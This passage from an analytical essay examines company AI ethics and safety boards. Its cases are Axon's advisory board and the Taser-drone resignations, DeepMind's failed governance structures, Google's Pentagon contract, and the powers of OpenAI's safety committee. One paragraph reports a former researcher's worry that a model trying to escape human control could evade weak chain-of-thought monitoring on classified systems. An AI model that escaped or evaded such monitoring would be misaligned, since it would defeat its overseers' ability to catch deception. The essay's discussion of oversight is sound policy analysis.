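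In return, members agreed to keep products in development secret. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but had to stay silent if Axon dropped it. The public record therefore probably leaves out any product that the board persuaded Axon to drop early in development, when members thought their advice did the most good.

### Face recognition on body cameras

The board spent much of its first year on face recognition. Members and Axon staff imagined three of the less controversial uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. They asked what problem each use would solve, how likely it was to work, and what harm it could do, including harm from police later using it for other purposes. All three proved more complicated than they had seemed. For example,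 members were unsure how often police take drivers to the station just to identify them, so they could not tell how much the first use would help.

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology performed poorly in real-world conditions, and worse on women, young people and people of color. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. It strongly supported software that only detects faces, because police can use it to obscure them before releasing a video. Members said they would reconsider face matching if it became far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups.

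Axon accepted the advice, and Friedman applauded the company in the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, promised only that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

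Axon gave up little by following the advice. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and Smith mentioned technical limits as well as ethical concerns. A body camera's battery could not have lasted through a shift of continuous face scanning. Axon might well have held off on face matching without the board's advice. The board's contribution was probably a public commitment, which is harder to abandon quietly than a private plan.

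### Products that Axon changed

Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars that reads license plates, was a more demanding case because Axon was already developing it. The Policing Project's *Second Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* had already described plate readers as widespread and severely under-regulated. After a series of meetings, Axon agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

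In 2020 the board also reviewed a feature that let the public capture social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, and about whether people could safely submit evidence of police misconduct. In response, Axon disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen, its platform for collecting evidence from the public.

It isn't clear how much Axon gave up. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*, a shorter summary, says Axon discontinued the feature altogether rather than just disconnecting it from one platform. Either way, Axon changed something it had developed because the board objected. A documented reversal like this would be the strongest kind of evidence that a board has had an effect, but the accounts all come from the board and the organisation that staffed it.

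The board also gave unsolicited advice. Its members kept telling Axon that the company's real customers were the communities that police serve, not the police. The Policing Project reported that, as a result, Axon set up a coalition of community leaders and made the board's questions about benefits and harms part of its product development. Axon also hired a vice-president of community impact from the Policing Project.

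### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire from a distance. The best argument for it was that police in the United States shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. A Taser has a range of at most 25 feet, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead.

*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent over a year on the idea. The board considered only a pilot, in which police would use the drone where it would be dangerous for an officer to go near someone, and it drew up a long list of safeguards. A person would have to decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Police would need permission from legislators, and Axon would have to be able to disable the drones of any customer who misused them.

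Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers lead police to use more force overall, which found mixed evidence. In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and they did not use guns less, but the use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, though more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for Taser training.

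In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even the limited pilot. Members voted on the assumption that Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four in favour thought the safeguards would reduce the harms enough to justify a trial in a few cities. The eight against thought the main problem was the state of American policing, which Axon could not change. Many police departments fail to enforce their own rules, officers almost never pay damages themselves, and officers dismissed for misconduct often find work at another department. Members also feared that competitors would release armed drones without the safeguards, and that Axon would then weaken its own to keep up.

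On 2 June, before the board had explained its reasons to Axon, the company announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Smith said the killing of 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, had prompted the decision. The drones might be kept in school ceilings until a remote operator, guided by a network of cameras, flew them at the attacker. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Smith comparing them to fire sprinklers.

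The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had proposed no safeguards for using drones against them. Many members thought Axon's plan was impractical. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can make a Taser useless, and a drone would have to get through closed doors. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. The plan also relied on constant camera surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

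Axon told board members about the announcement shortly before making it, and they pleaded with the company to hold back. Many felt Axon was exploiting the shootings. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith rejected this and said the drone idea needed to be part of the public debate about school safety.

Four days after the announcement, nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they had only ever been advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but said that this time the company had also bypassed its commitment to consult them. The board had twelve members by then, according to Friedman and colleagues, though some accounts give eleven, its size in 2019. An Associated Press story in Ada Derana's *AI-powered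 police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025) counts eight resignations, but nine people signed the statement.

Axon halted the project on the day of the resignations, Balsamo (2022) reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. In remarks that Government Fleet published, Smith now called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said it was a long way off.

A year of study and a two-to-one vote had not stopped Axon, but the resignations apparently did, at least for a time, though criticism from other people may also have contributed. Axon did not give up the idea. In January 2023 Friedman and colleagues noted that Smith was trying to persuade teachers, policymakers and the public to accept armed drones, and The Markup reported that by that September Axon had bought a maker of military drones. A board can also resign only once. This one disbanded soon afterwards, and Axon lost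 the advisers who knew its products best.

### What happened to the face recognition advice

In the same year, Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders, academics and restorative justice advocates from the United States and Britain. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The old board didn't have time to review every product either, but it had decided for itself to concentrate on AI.

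In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a limited trial of whether the technology works for the force. The cameras compared faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people, most of whom the police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape. About 50 officers took part. They did not learn of any matches while on patrol, because trained colleagues checked the results afterwards.

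Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch, and said face recognition had become much more accurate since 2019. Axon (2025) wrote that it was proceeding with "insights" from its new council. We can infer from this that the council was involved in some way, but not whether it supported the trial.

Axon had only promised not to sell face matching "at this time", so the trial does not strictly break that promise, but it may not meet the old board's conditions. Axon acknowledges that distance, lighting and camera angle can still make face recognition less accurate for people with darker skin. Friedman wanted more evidence that the technology had improved and said the company should disclose its evaluations. The board had also wanted an open, democratic process before any police force adopted face recognition, but Friedman thought Axon had simply found a police force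 willing to go ahead.

Local oversight of the trial was disputed too. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment the day they announced the trial, and her office warned that it had not given its approval. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but not get permission, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The city's police commission had reviewed the project in September and raised no objection because it was only a test. A fault then stopped the system from matching faces for a week.

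The board's advice on face recognition therefore held for more than six years, over half of that time after the board had gone. But the advice depended on conditions, and someone had to judge whether Axon had met them, which the board had intended to do itself.

### Other companies' boards

DeepMind's health division had a panel with more freedom to criticise. In 2016 DeepMind asked nine public figures, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, to examine its work with Britain's National Health Service. They were unpaid, could commission their own investigations and published annual reports. Much of their work concerned Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient might have a serious kidney problem. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for the project, and in July 2017 the British data protection regulator ruled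 that the trust had broken the law by sharing them.

In its first report, published the same week, the panel criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear, and DeepMind for not involving patients and the public enough. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the health service and its rules on patient data were. By then, however, it had faced more than a year of bad press as well as the regulator's investigation, so the panel cannot claim much of the credit. In its second report, in 2018, the panel raised the larger question of how much power DeepMind and its parent company might gain over the health service. The panel was free to publish whatever it liked, but that did not protect it from a reorganisation, and it came to an end after Google announced that November that it would take over the Streams team.

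Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council never gave any advice. Google announced its eight members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings for that year, on subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, turned down his seat. Google cancelled the council on 4 April. Because the dispute was about who should sit on the council, its collapse is evidence that a company can choose a board badly, but it doesn't tell us what outside experts can do for a product.

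Microsoft has an internal committee, Aether, and separately reviews "sensitive uses" of AI, such as those that could injure people, restrict their human rights or affect their access to jobs and services. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped found Aether, said in 2018 that its advice had led the company to give up significant sales. A year later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply face recognition for a California police agency's cars and body cameras because the technology would misidentify women and minorities too often. Axon's board reached the same conclusion two months later, but Microsoft was turning away a willing customer. Neither executive named the customers, and Smith's account does not establish that a committee's advice led to the refusal.

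OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. The council's eight members, who study subjects such as mental health and child development, advise OpenAI on how its products affect users' well-being. The company said it remained responsible for its own decisions. On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman said ChatGPT would start to allow erotica for age-verified adults. It is unclear from the two announcements whether OpenAI had asked for the council's views on that change.

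### Staff who work on ethics

Most ethical questions about a product never reach a board, so the outcome depends largely on the employees who deal with them day to day. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found that companies' policies had little connection with practice. Product teams worked towards launch dates and did not want delays. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to learn about products and persuade people. Workers who raised problems often put their careers at some risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

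An earlier study by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), drew on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees described companies that mostly acted in response to outside pressure, with unclear accountability and incentives that worked against responsible AI. Such interviews are good evidence of how the work feels and what obstructs it, but they can't be used to measure how often ethics staff change a product, and frustrated people may be more willing to talk. Still, the complaint about reorganisations fits what happened to DeepMind's panel, and in 2023 Microsoft laid off a whole team whose job was to help designers apply its AI principles.

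### Were product issues the easy case?

Axon's board was most successful when it asked for changes that still left the company with a product to sell. Axon could add safeguards to Fleet 3 and still have a plate reader, and it could remove the social media feature from Axon Citizen and keep the rest. On face recognition, the board asked Axon to give up a product that did not yet exist. The drone was different because Smith wanted it enough to announce it against the board's advice. Microsoft's refusals are the best counterexample because, if its executives' accounts are right, they cost the company sales.

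The board also had advantages that few boards on long-term safety will have. It heard about the drone early, had more than a year to study it, and could draw on research into real Tasers and police officers. The board saw and understood the plan but could not get the company to change it. Product issues may be easier for a board to see and understand, but this case suggests that a company is no more likely to give way on them than on long-term safety once its chief executive has decided.

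A veto might not have helped much either. The board had voted on a small pilot for police, but Axon announced drones for schools. Smith could still have made that announcement unless the veto also covered new uses of the same technology that the board had not reviewed.

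## DeepMind's attempts to set up a board for advanced AI

DeepMind's founders wanted a board with much more power than Axon's, which was advisory. When they sold the company to Google, they reportedly obtained a contract that would put any human-level AI they built under a board's control. They then spent years negotiating for a different board, with power over the whole laboratory. This is the fullest known case of a company trying to set up a board for long-term safety, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources and people with a stake in the story.

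### The contract behind the promise

In January 2014, Efrati reported only that the board was meant to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. Five years later, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* described the agreement in more detail, drawing on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. A person familiar with the deal said the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drafted, and that it put DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", under the control of an Ethics Board. The same person said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. Another source said DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, all sat on the board.

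If that description is right, the board had enormous power over AGI, which did not yet exist, but as far as we know it had none over existing systems. Its control would begin only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI. AI systems have become more general gradually, so Google could have built products on DeepMind's research for years without anyone making that decision. Many of the most dangerous decisions could have come before the board gained control.

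Google was also DeepMind's only shareholder, so if it had broken the agreement, DeepMind's directors might have had to sue the company that could dismiss them. The contract may have dealt with this, for instance by giving the founders a personal right to enforce it, but DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions.

### A secret board and its meeting at SpaceX

The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times and by January 2017 had received one answer on the record. Hassabis gave it in January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters. He said its purpose so far was "to educate the people on that board as to the issues", and that it had done nothing major enough to announce.

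A year later a spokesperson said that DeepMind wanted independent experts from outside AI, who needed time to learn about the technology. That is a fair reason for a slow start, since members who don't understand a system can't judge its dangers, but it doesn't explain why their names had to stay secret. Lucid.AI, a small Texas company, had a six-person ethics board whose members were publicly known.

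Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, gives a less encouraging account of the board's progress. Its members met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and the meeting ended without conclusions. Musk, who hosted it, went on to help found OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind. OpenAI was announced that December, a month before Hassabis told reporters that the board was progressing very well.

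This was a problem even if Musk never misused anything he heard. To oversee a laboratory, a board has to know what the lab is building and how close it is to succeeding, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. Few people in 2015 both understood advanced AI and took its dangers seriously, and some of them wanted to build it themselves. After one of them started doing so, DeepMind had good reason to tell outsiders less, which limits what a board can do.

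### Three seats each

DeepMind's founders then tried to change who controlled its decisions by seeking a separate legal structure within Alphabet, the holding company that became Google's parent in 2015. Alphabet was meant to contain businesses with some independence from Google. In Mallaby's account, a board of nine would oversee the laboratory, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

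If such a board decided by simple majority, a proposal would need five votes to pass. Neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could reach five without at least two of the independents, so the independents would settle any dispute in which the two companies voted as blocs. This was a real concession to outsiders, and it made the choice of independents the most important detail of the plan. A veto over candidates would let Alphabet choose people likely to side with it, while the same power would give DeepMind's founders control of a company they had already sold.

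In 2016 the plan reached the term sheet stage. A term sheet summarises the main points of a deal before lawyers turn them into contracts, and it usually leaves both sides free to withdraw. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products. He had a point, because DeepMind's research already had uses elsewhere in Alphabet, such as cooling Google's data centres, and a board that could restrict the research could also restrict what Google sold. Google would also have kept paying for the research. According to Hodson, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017.

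The founders also prepared to leave Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion towards an independent laboratory. The threat had some force because many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would not have wanted them to end up at Facebook or Apple. But without the £54 million it charged other Alphabet companies for its services, DeepMind would have lost £336 million in 2017. With losses of that size, Hoffman's pledge, about £775 million at that year's exchange rate, would have lasted only a little over two years, and training larger models would have used it up sooner.

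Leaving would have been costly for the founders as well. Part of Google's purchase price was an earn-out, which founders receive only if they stay for an agreed time, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had extended theirs by two years. The founders could resign and hire their colleagues, but Google would still own DeepMind.

Larry Page, who had been sympathetic to DeepMind, ran Alphabet until December 2019. Pichai, who had objected to the plan, then replaced him while continuing to run Google. Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), DeepMind's founders had also considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

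Hassabis told staff on a video call that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. According to The Verge, this was the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and was proud to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". The fate of the 2014 board remained unclear.

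DeepMind was represented on the council. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that Suleyman, who by then worked at Google, was a member and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. Such a council has the opposite weakness to Axon's board. Its members can stop a project because they run the company, but they are also responsible for its profits, and no outsider has the deciding vote.

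### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis told Mallaby that in the negotiations with Google he had wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He came to think this was the wrong thing to ask for, and now considers it very difficult in practice. A governance board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He trusted a safety charter no more than a board, because people who draw bright lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. He decided instead to work more closely with Google and earn its trust, so that he would have a say when a safety issue came up.

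His point about charters has some merit. People writing rules for AI in 2014 could hardly have foreseen chatbots with hundreds of millions of users or agents that break into other companies' computers. But this is a reason to have a board, which can judge cases nobody foresaw. His doubt about boards applies at least as much to executives, who work under the same pressure and have more to lose by resisting it. He also calls for a US standards body, which *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* compares to FINRA, the supervisor of American stockbrokers. This suggests he still thinks some governance structures are worth having, if they apply to every company.

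For a time, Hassabis's approach seemed to work. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put him in charge of the combined laboratory (Fortune, 2023). He had failed to separate DeepMind from Google, but he now led the work on Google's most important models.

That influence was personal, and he has since given up much of it. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis announced that he would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) quotes him as saying he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time for the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its former chief technology officer, now leads the laboratory and reports directly to Pichai. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan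 (2026) reports that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

Hassabis may still have a good deal of influence as chair. But his successor, Kavukcuoglu, will have to earn Pichai's trust for himself, whereas he would have inherited a board's powers.

### Who reviews advanced AI at Google now

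Google DeepMind has two safety councils of its own. In April 2025 the company described the Responsibility and Safety Council as an internal group that checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs were Ibrahim and Helen King, who worked on responsibility at the laboratory. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, analysed the risks of AGI and recommended safety measures. It therefore has a mandate for long-term safety, and Legg has worried about human extinction since before Google bought DeepMind, but both councils are only advisory.

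A council depends on the staff who test models for it, and Google has just moved many of them. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that in early September a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the department that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. According to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify dangers in new models. It is too early to tell whether they were right, but the move puts the testers further from the researchers who build the models and closer to colleagues whose job is to present Google favourably to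 governments.

The best-known recent decision to follow an internal review at Google concerned weapons, not AGI. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, a few weeks after submitting a successful proposal. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records indicating that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. This is close to a documented reversal, because Google had already entered the contest, but the official reason was different, and it is unclear which body carried out the review or what it advised. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former safety researcher there and a severe critic of the company, took the case as a sign that Google's ethics review can sometimes stop a project.

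### Turner's account of the military contract

Two months later Google signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon, and Turner resigned over it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he contrasts the agreement with earlier commitments. Hassabis had said that the terms of the 2014 sale ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology by armed forces or intelligence agencies. In 2018 DeepMind and its founders pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Google's AI principles, published that year, ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both prohibitions in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

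Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use". Turner responded with a 25-page proposal that included contract language and a new review body. The body would have seven senior members, two of them from Google's cloud business, and it would only advise. But if executives overruled it, Google's AI staff would be told in a yearly report, and executives could not dissolve the body without advance notice and a list of the problems it had found. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an assessment, and a few weeks later Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

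The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust safety filters at the government's request.

Google says that offering its commercial models on standard industry terms is a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis had defended the change of principles in a 2025 interview. He said the world had become more dangerous and companies needed to work with governments, but that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the benefits of any project must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. Anthropic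 refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

Turner took part in these events and had a cause to advance, and parts of his account are guesswork. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that neither Hassabis nor Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, fought hard against it, but they may have tried in private and lost. Permission in a contract also doesn't prove that anyone has put Gemini into an autonomous weapon. However, Turner relies mainly on public texts to judge whether the commitments held. Google deleted the prohibitions from its principles, and a contract for any lawful purpose is incompatible with a ban on all military use.

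Turner also raises a long-term safety issue. Google's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of deception. Google's staff cannot do this on the Pentagon's classified systems, which are cut off from Google's, and Turner doubts that the military will have people trained to do it. A model that was trying to escape human control would then have weak supervision and access to powerful equipment. His doubt about staffing is a prediction, and the military could prove him wrong by hiring and training people to do the monitoring.

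The contract also limits what a review can achieve. It is classified and allows any lawful purpose, so Google's reviewers may never learn of a use they would have opposed. In the drone contest, by contrast, they had a specific weapon to assess.

Turner concludes that "a seat at the table" does not work and that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve. He acknowledges that his own proposal also depended on one person's position, because the chief scientist was to appoint the review body. Dean, then chief scientist, left Google in August 2026, less than five months after Turner suggested the idea to him over lunch. A successor could have appointed weaker members without breaking any rules.

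Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, said the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Staff who were trying to form a union told Fortune (2026) that they wanted a place in the ethics review, or even on Alphabet's board.

### Why the attempts failed

Rivalry contributed to the board's trouble in 2015, when its host went on to help start a competing laboratory. It explains little of the later trouble, because from 2016 DeepMind was negotiating with its own parent company over which of them would control the technology.

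The focus on AGI made an agreement harder to reach, mainly because a board for AGI needs a say over general-purpose research, which is also the source of a company's future products, and less because catastrophe seemed remote or speculative. An owner will resist such a board much more strongly than one like DeepMind's health panel, which could criticise one app without threatening the rest of Google. A more familiar topic would probably not have saved the nine-member board, since the military commitments were plainly worded and concerned a subject that everyone understands, and they did not last either.

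The best explanation is that DeepMind's founders lacked secure legal power. After the sale, any new safeguard needed Google's consent, and Google had less reason to give it as AI became more valuable. The terms the founders had already won were also hard to protect, because the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and Google owned DeepMind. If Hodson's source is right, the founders used the time when they had the most bargaining power to secure control of a future AGI, but not of the decisions that would lead to it. They later tried to obtain a new structure, which suggests that they did not consider the contract sufficient.

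But legal power might not have changed the outcome in 2026. If the nine-member board had existed and voted on the Pentagon contract, rejecting it would have taken five votes. Alphabet's three members would have seen what happened to Anthropic, and DeepMind's three might well have followed Hassabis, who had publicly defended working with governments. The three independents could have forced a debate but could not have rejected the contract by themselves.

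## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

DeepMind's founders spent years asking the company's owner for legal power over the laboratory. OpenAI's directors had that power from the beginning, because OpenAI started as a nonprofit whose board controlled the business that grew out of it. In November 2023 the board used this power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within five days.

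### The dismissal that did not last

The directors said Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to remove him, but investors pressed for his return, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman came back, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

Both later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which a federal jury decided in OpenAI's favour, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Courthouse News reports that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. McCauley also accused Altman of dishonesty, including about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who also had concerns, testified that at the time she thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating.

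OpenAI's directors had the legal power to appoint a new chief executive, but that wasn't enough once employees the company depended on were ready to resign. The directors couldn't make anyone work for the new chief executive, and they had given the staff very little explanation.

The episode is better evidence about boards that try to replace a popular boss than about safety committees. A committee that asks for a month's delay leaves everyone in their jobs, and many of the staff might support it. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom the company had just dismissed.

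### A joint board with Microsoft

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI explained that October that either company needed the board's approval to release a model above a certain level of capability. The board strongly emphasized adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and also considered alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The board did not decide whether to train a model.

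At least one release reportedly bypassed it. Campbell brought up the case in the Musk trial. In TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she says that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". A right of approval is worth little if people can release a model without asking, and they are most likely to pick up that habit on models that seem harmless. (Campbell was not uniformly hostile to OpenAI. She agreed with its lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company.)

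### From recommendations to formal powers

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after it disbanded a team that had worked on controlling the existential dangers of AI. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards, but it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named its first members as Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to review his own decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

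After the review, OpenAI accepted the committee's recommendation of "independent governance" for safety and security. Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Zico Kolter became its chair. According to Quartz, the other three members were D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Seligman, a former Sony executive; and the retired general. Kolter heads a university's machine learning department, and nobody else on the committee had a comparable background in AI research. That September the committee also reviewed the results of safety tests on o1, a new model, and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether it was fit to launch.

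In October 2025, OpenAI made commitments about the committee's powers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because it needed them not to block its restructuring. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

### The terms of October 2025

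The main terms appear in two documents, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They agree on most points:

- The committee's authority includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, in both the development and the deployment of models.
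- It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of its board and receives whatever information the directors receive.

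California's agreement also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The power to go beyond the risk thresholds is valuable because the committee can use it to stop a model that has passed every test. It also addresses Hassabis's complaint about bright lines drawn years in advance, since the committee can act before a model crosses one.

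The committee's power to halt covers a model's release, but the agreements do not expressly mention stopping a training run or a model's internal use. The approval right may cover both, since the committee's authority extends to development. Outsiders can't be sure, because OpenAI has not published the contract. Under California's agreement, the right should also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the public doesn't know what that practice was.

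The duty to consider only the mission also leaves directors some discretion. They can't approve a risky model because the company needs the money, but they can disagree about what benefits humanity. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, once wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They argued that wide access to AI helps society learn to withstand it. A director who agreed could approve a quick release without considering profit.

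Kolter, the committee's chair, must receive the information that the company's directors receive, but if managers don't tell the directors about a failed safeguard, the agreement gives him no automatic way to hear of it. The committee could overcome this with help from the rest of the nonprofit's board. Under California's agreement, the company must provide, without charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, including access to models and employees. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

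It is unclear whether the nonprofit has used this right to strengthen its oversight. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". His description of the nonprofit is hard to reconcile with the committee's powers.

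Another weakness is that the two boards overlap, as Taylor's two positions show. In early September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A member voting on whether to halt a release must legally ignore the lost revenue, but may have to discuss it with the same executives the next day. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The agreements gave the nonprofit until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board.

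### How a decision reaches the committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, several people or groups, in turn, handle a decision about a dangerous capability. The last row of the table lists the additional powers in the agreements with the attorneys general.

| Who | What they do | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who test models | Measure a model's capabilities and try to defeat its safeguards | Which results to pass on, and how to present them |
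| Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards | What to recommend |
| OpenAI's management | Considers the recommendations | Whether to approve or reject them |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees management's decisions | Whether to require more safeguards or halt the release |

The Safety Advisory Group is not independent of management. Under an earlier version of the framework, which followed the 2023 crisis, the chief executive appointed its members to one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. By the time the committee considers a model, OpenAI's executives have usually decided how dangerous they think it is. A committee with no staff must then rely on the executives' analysis or ask for more.

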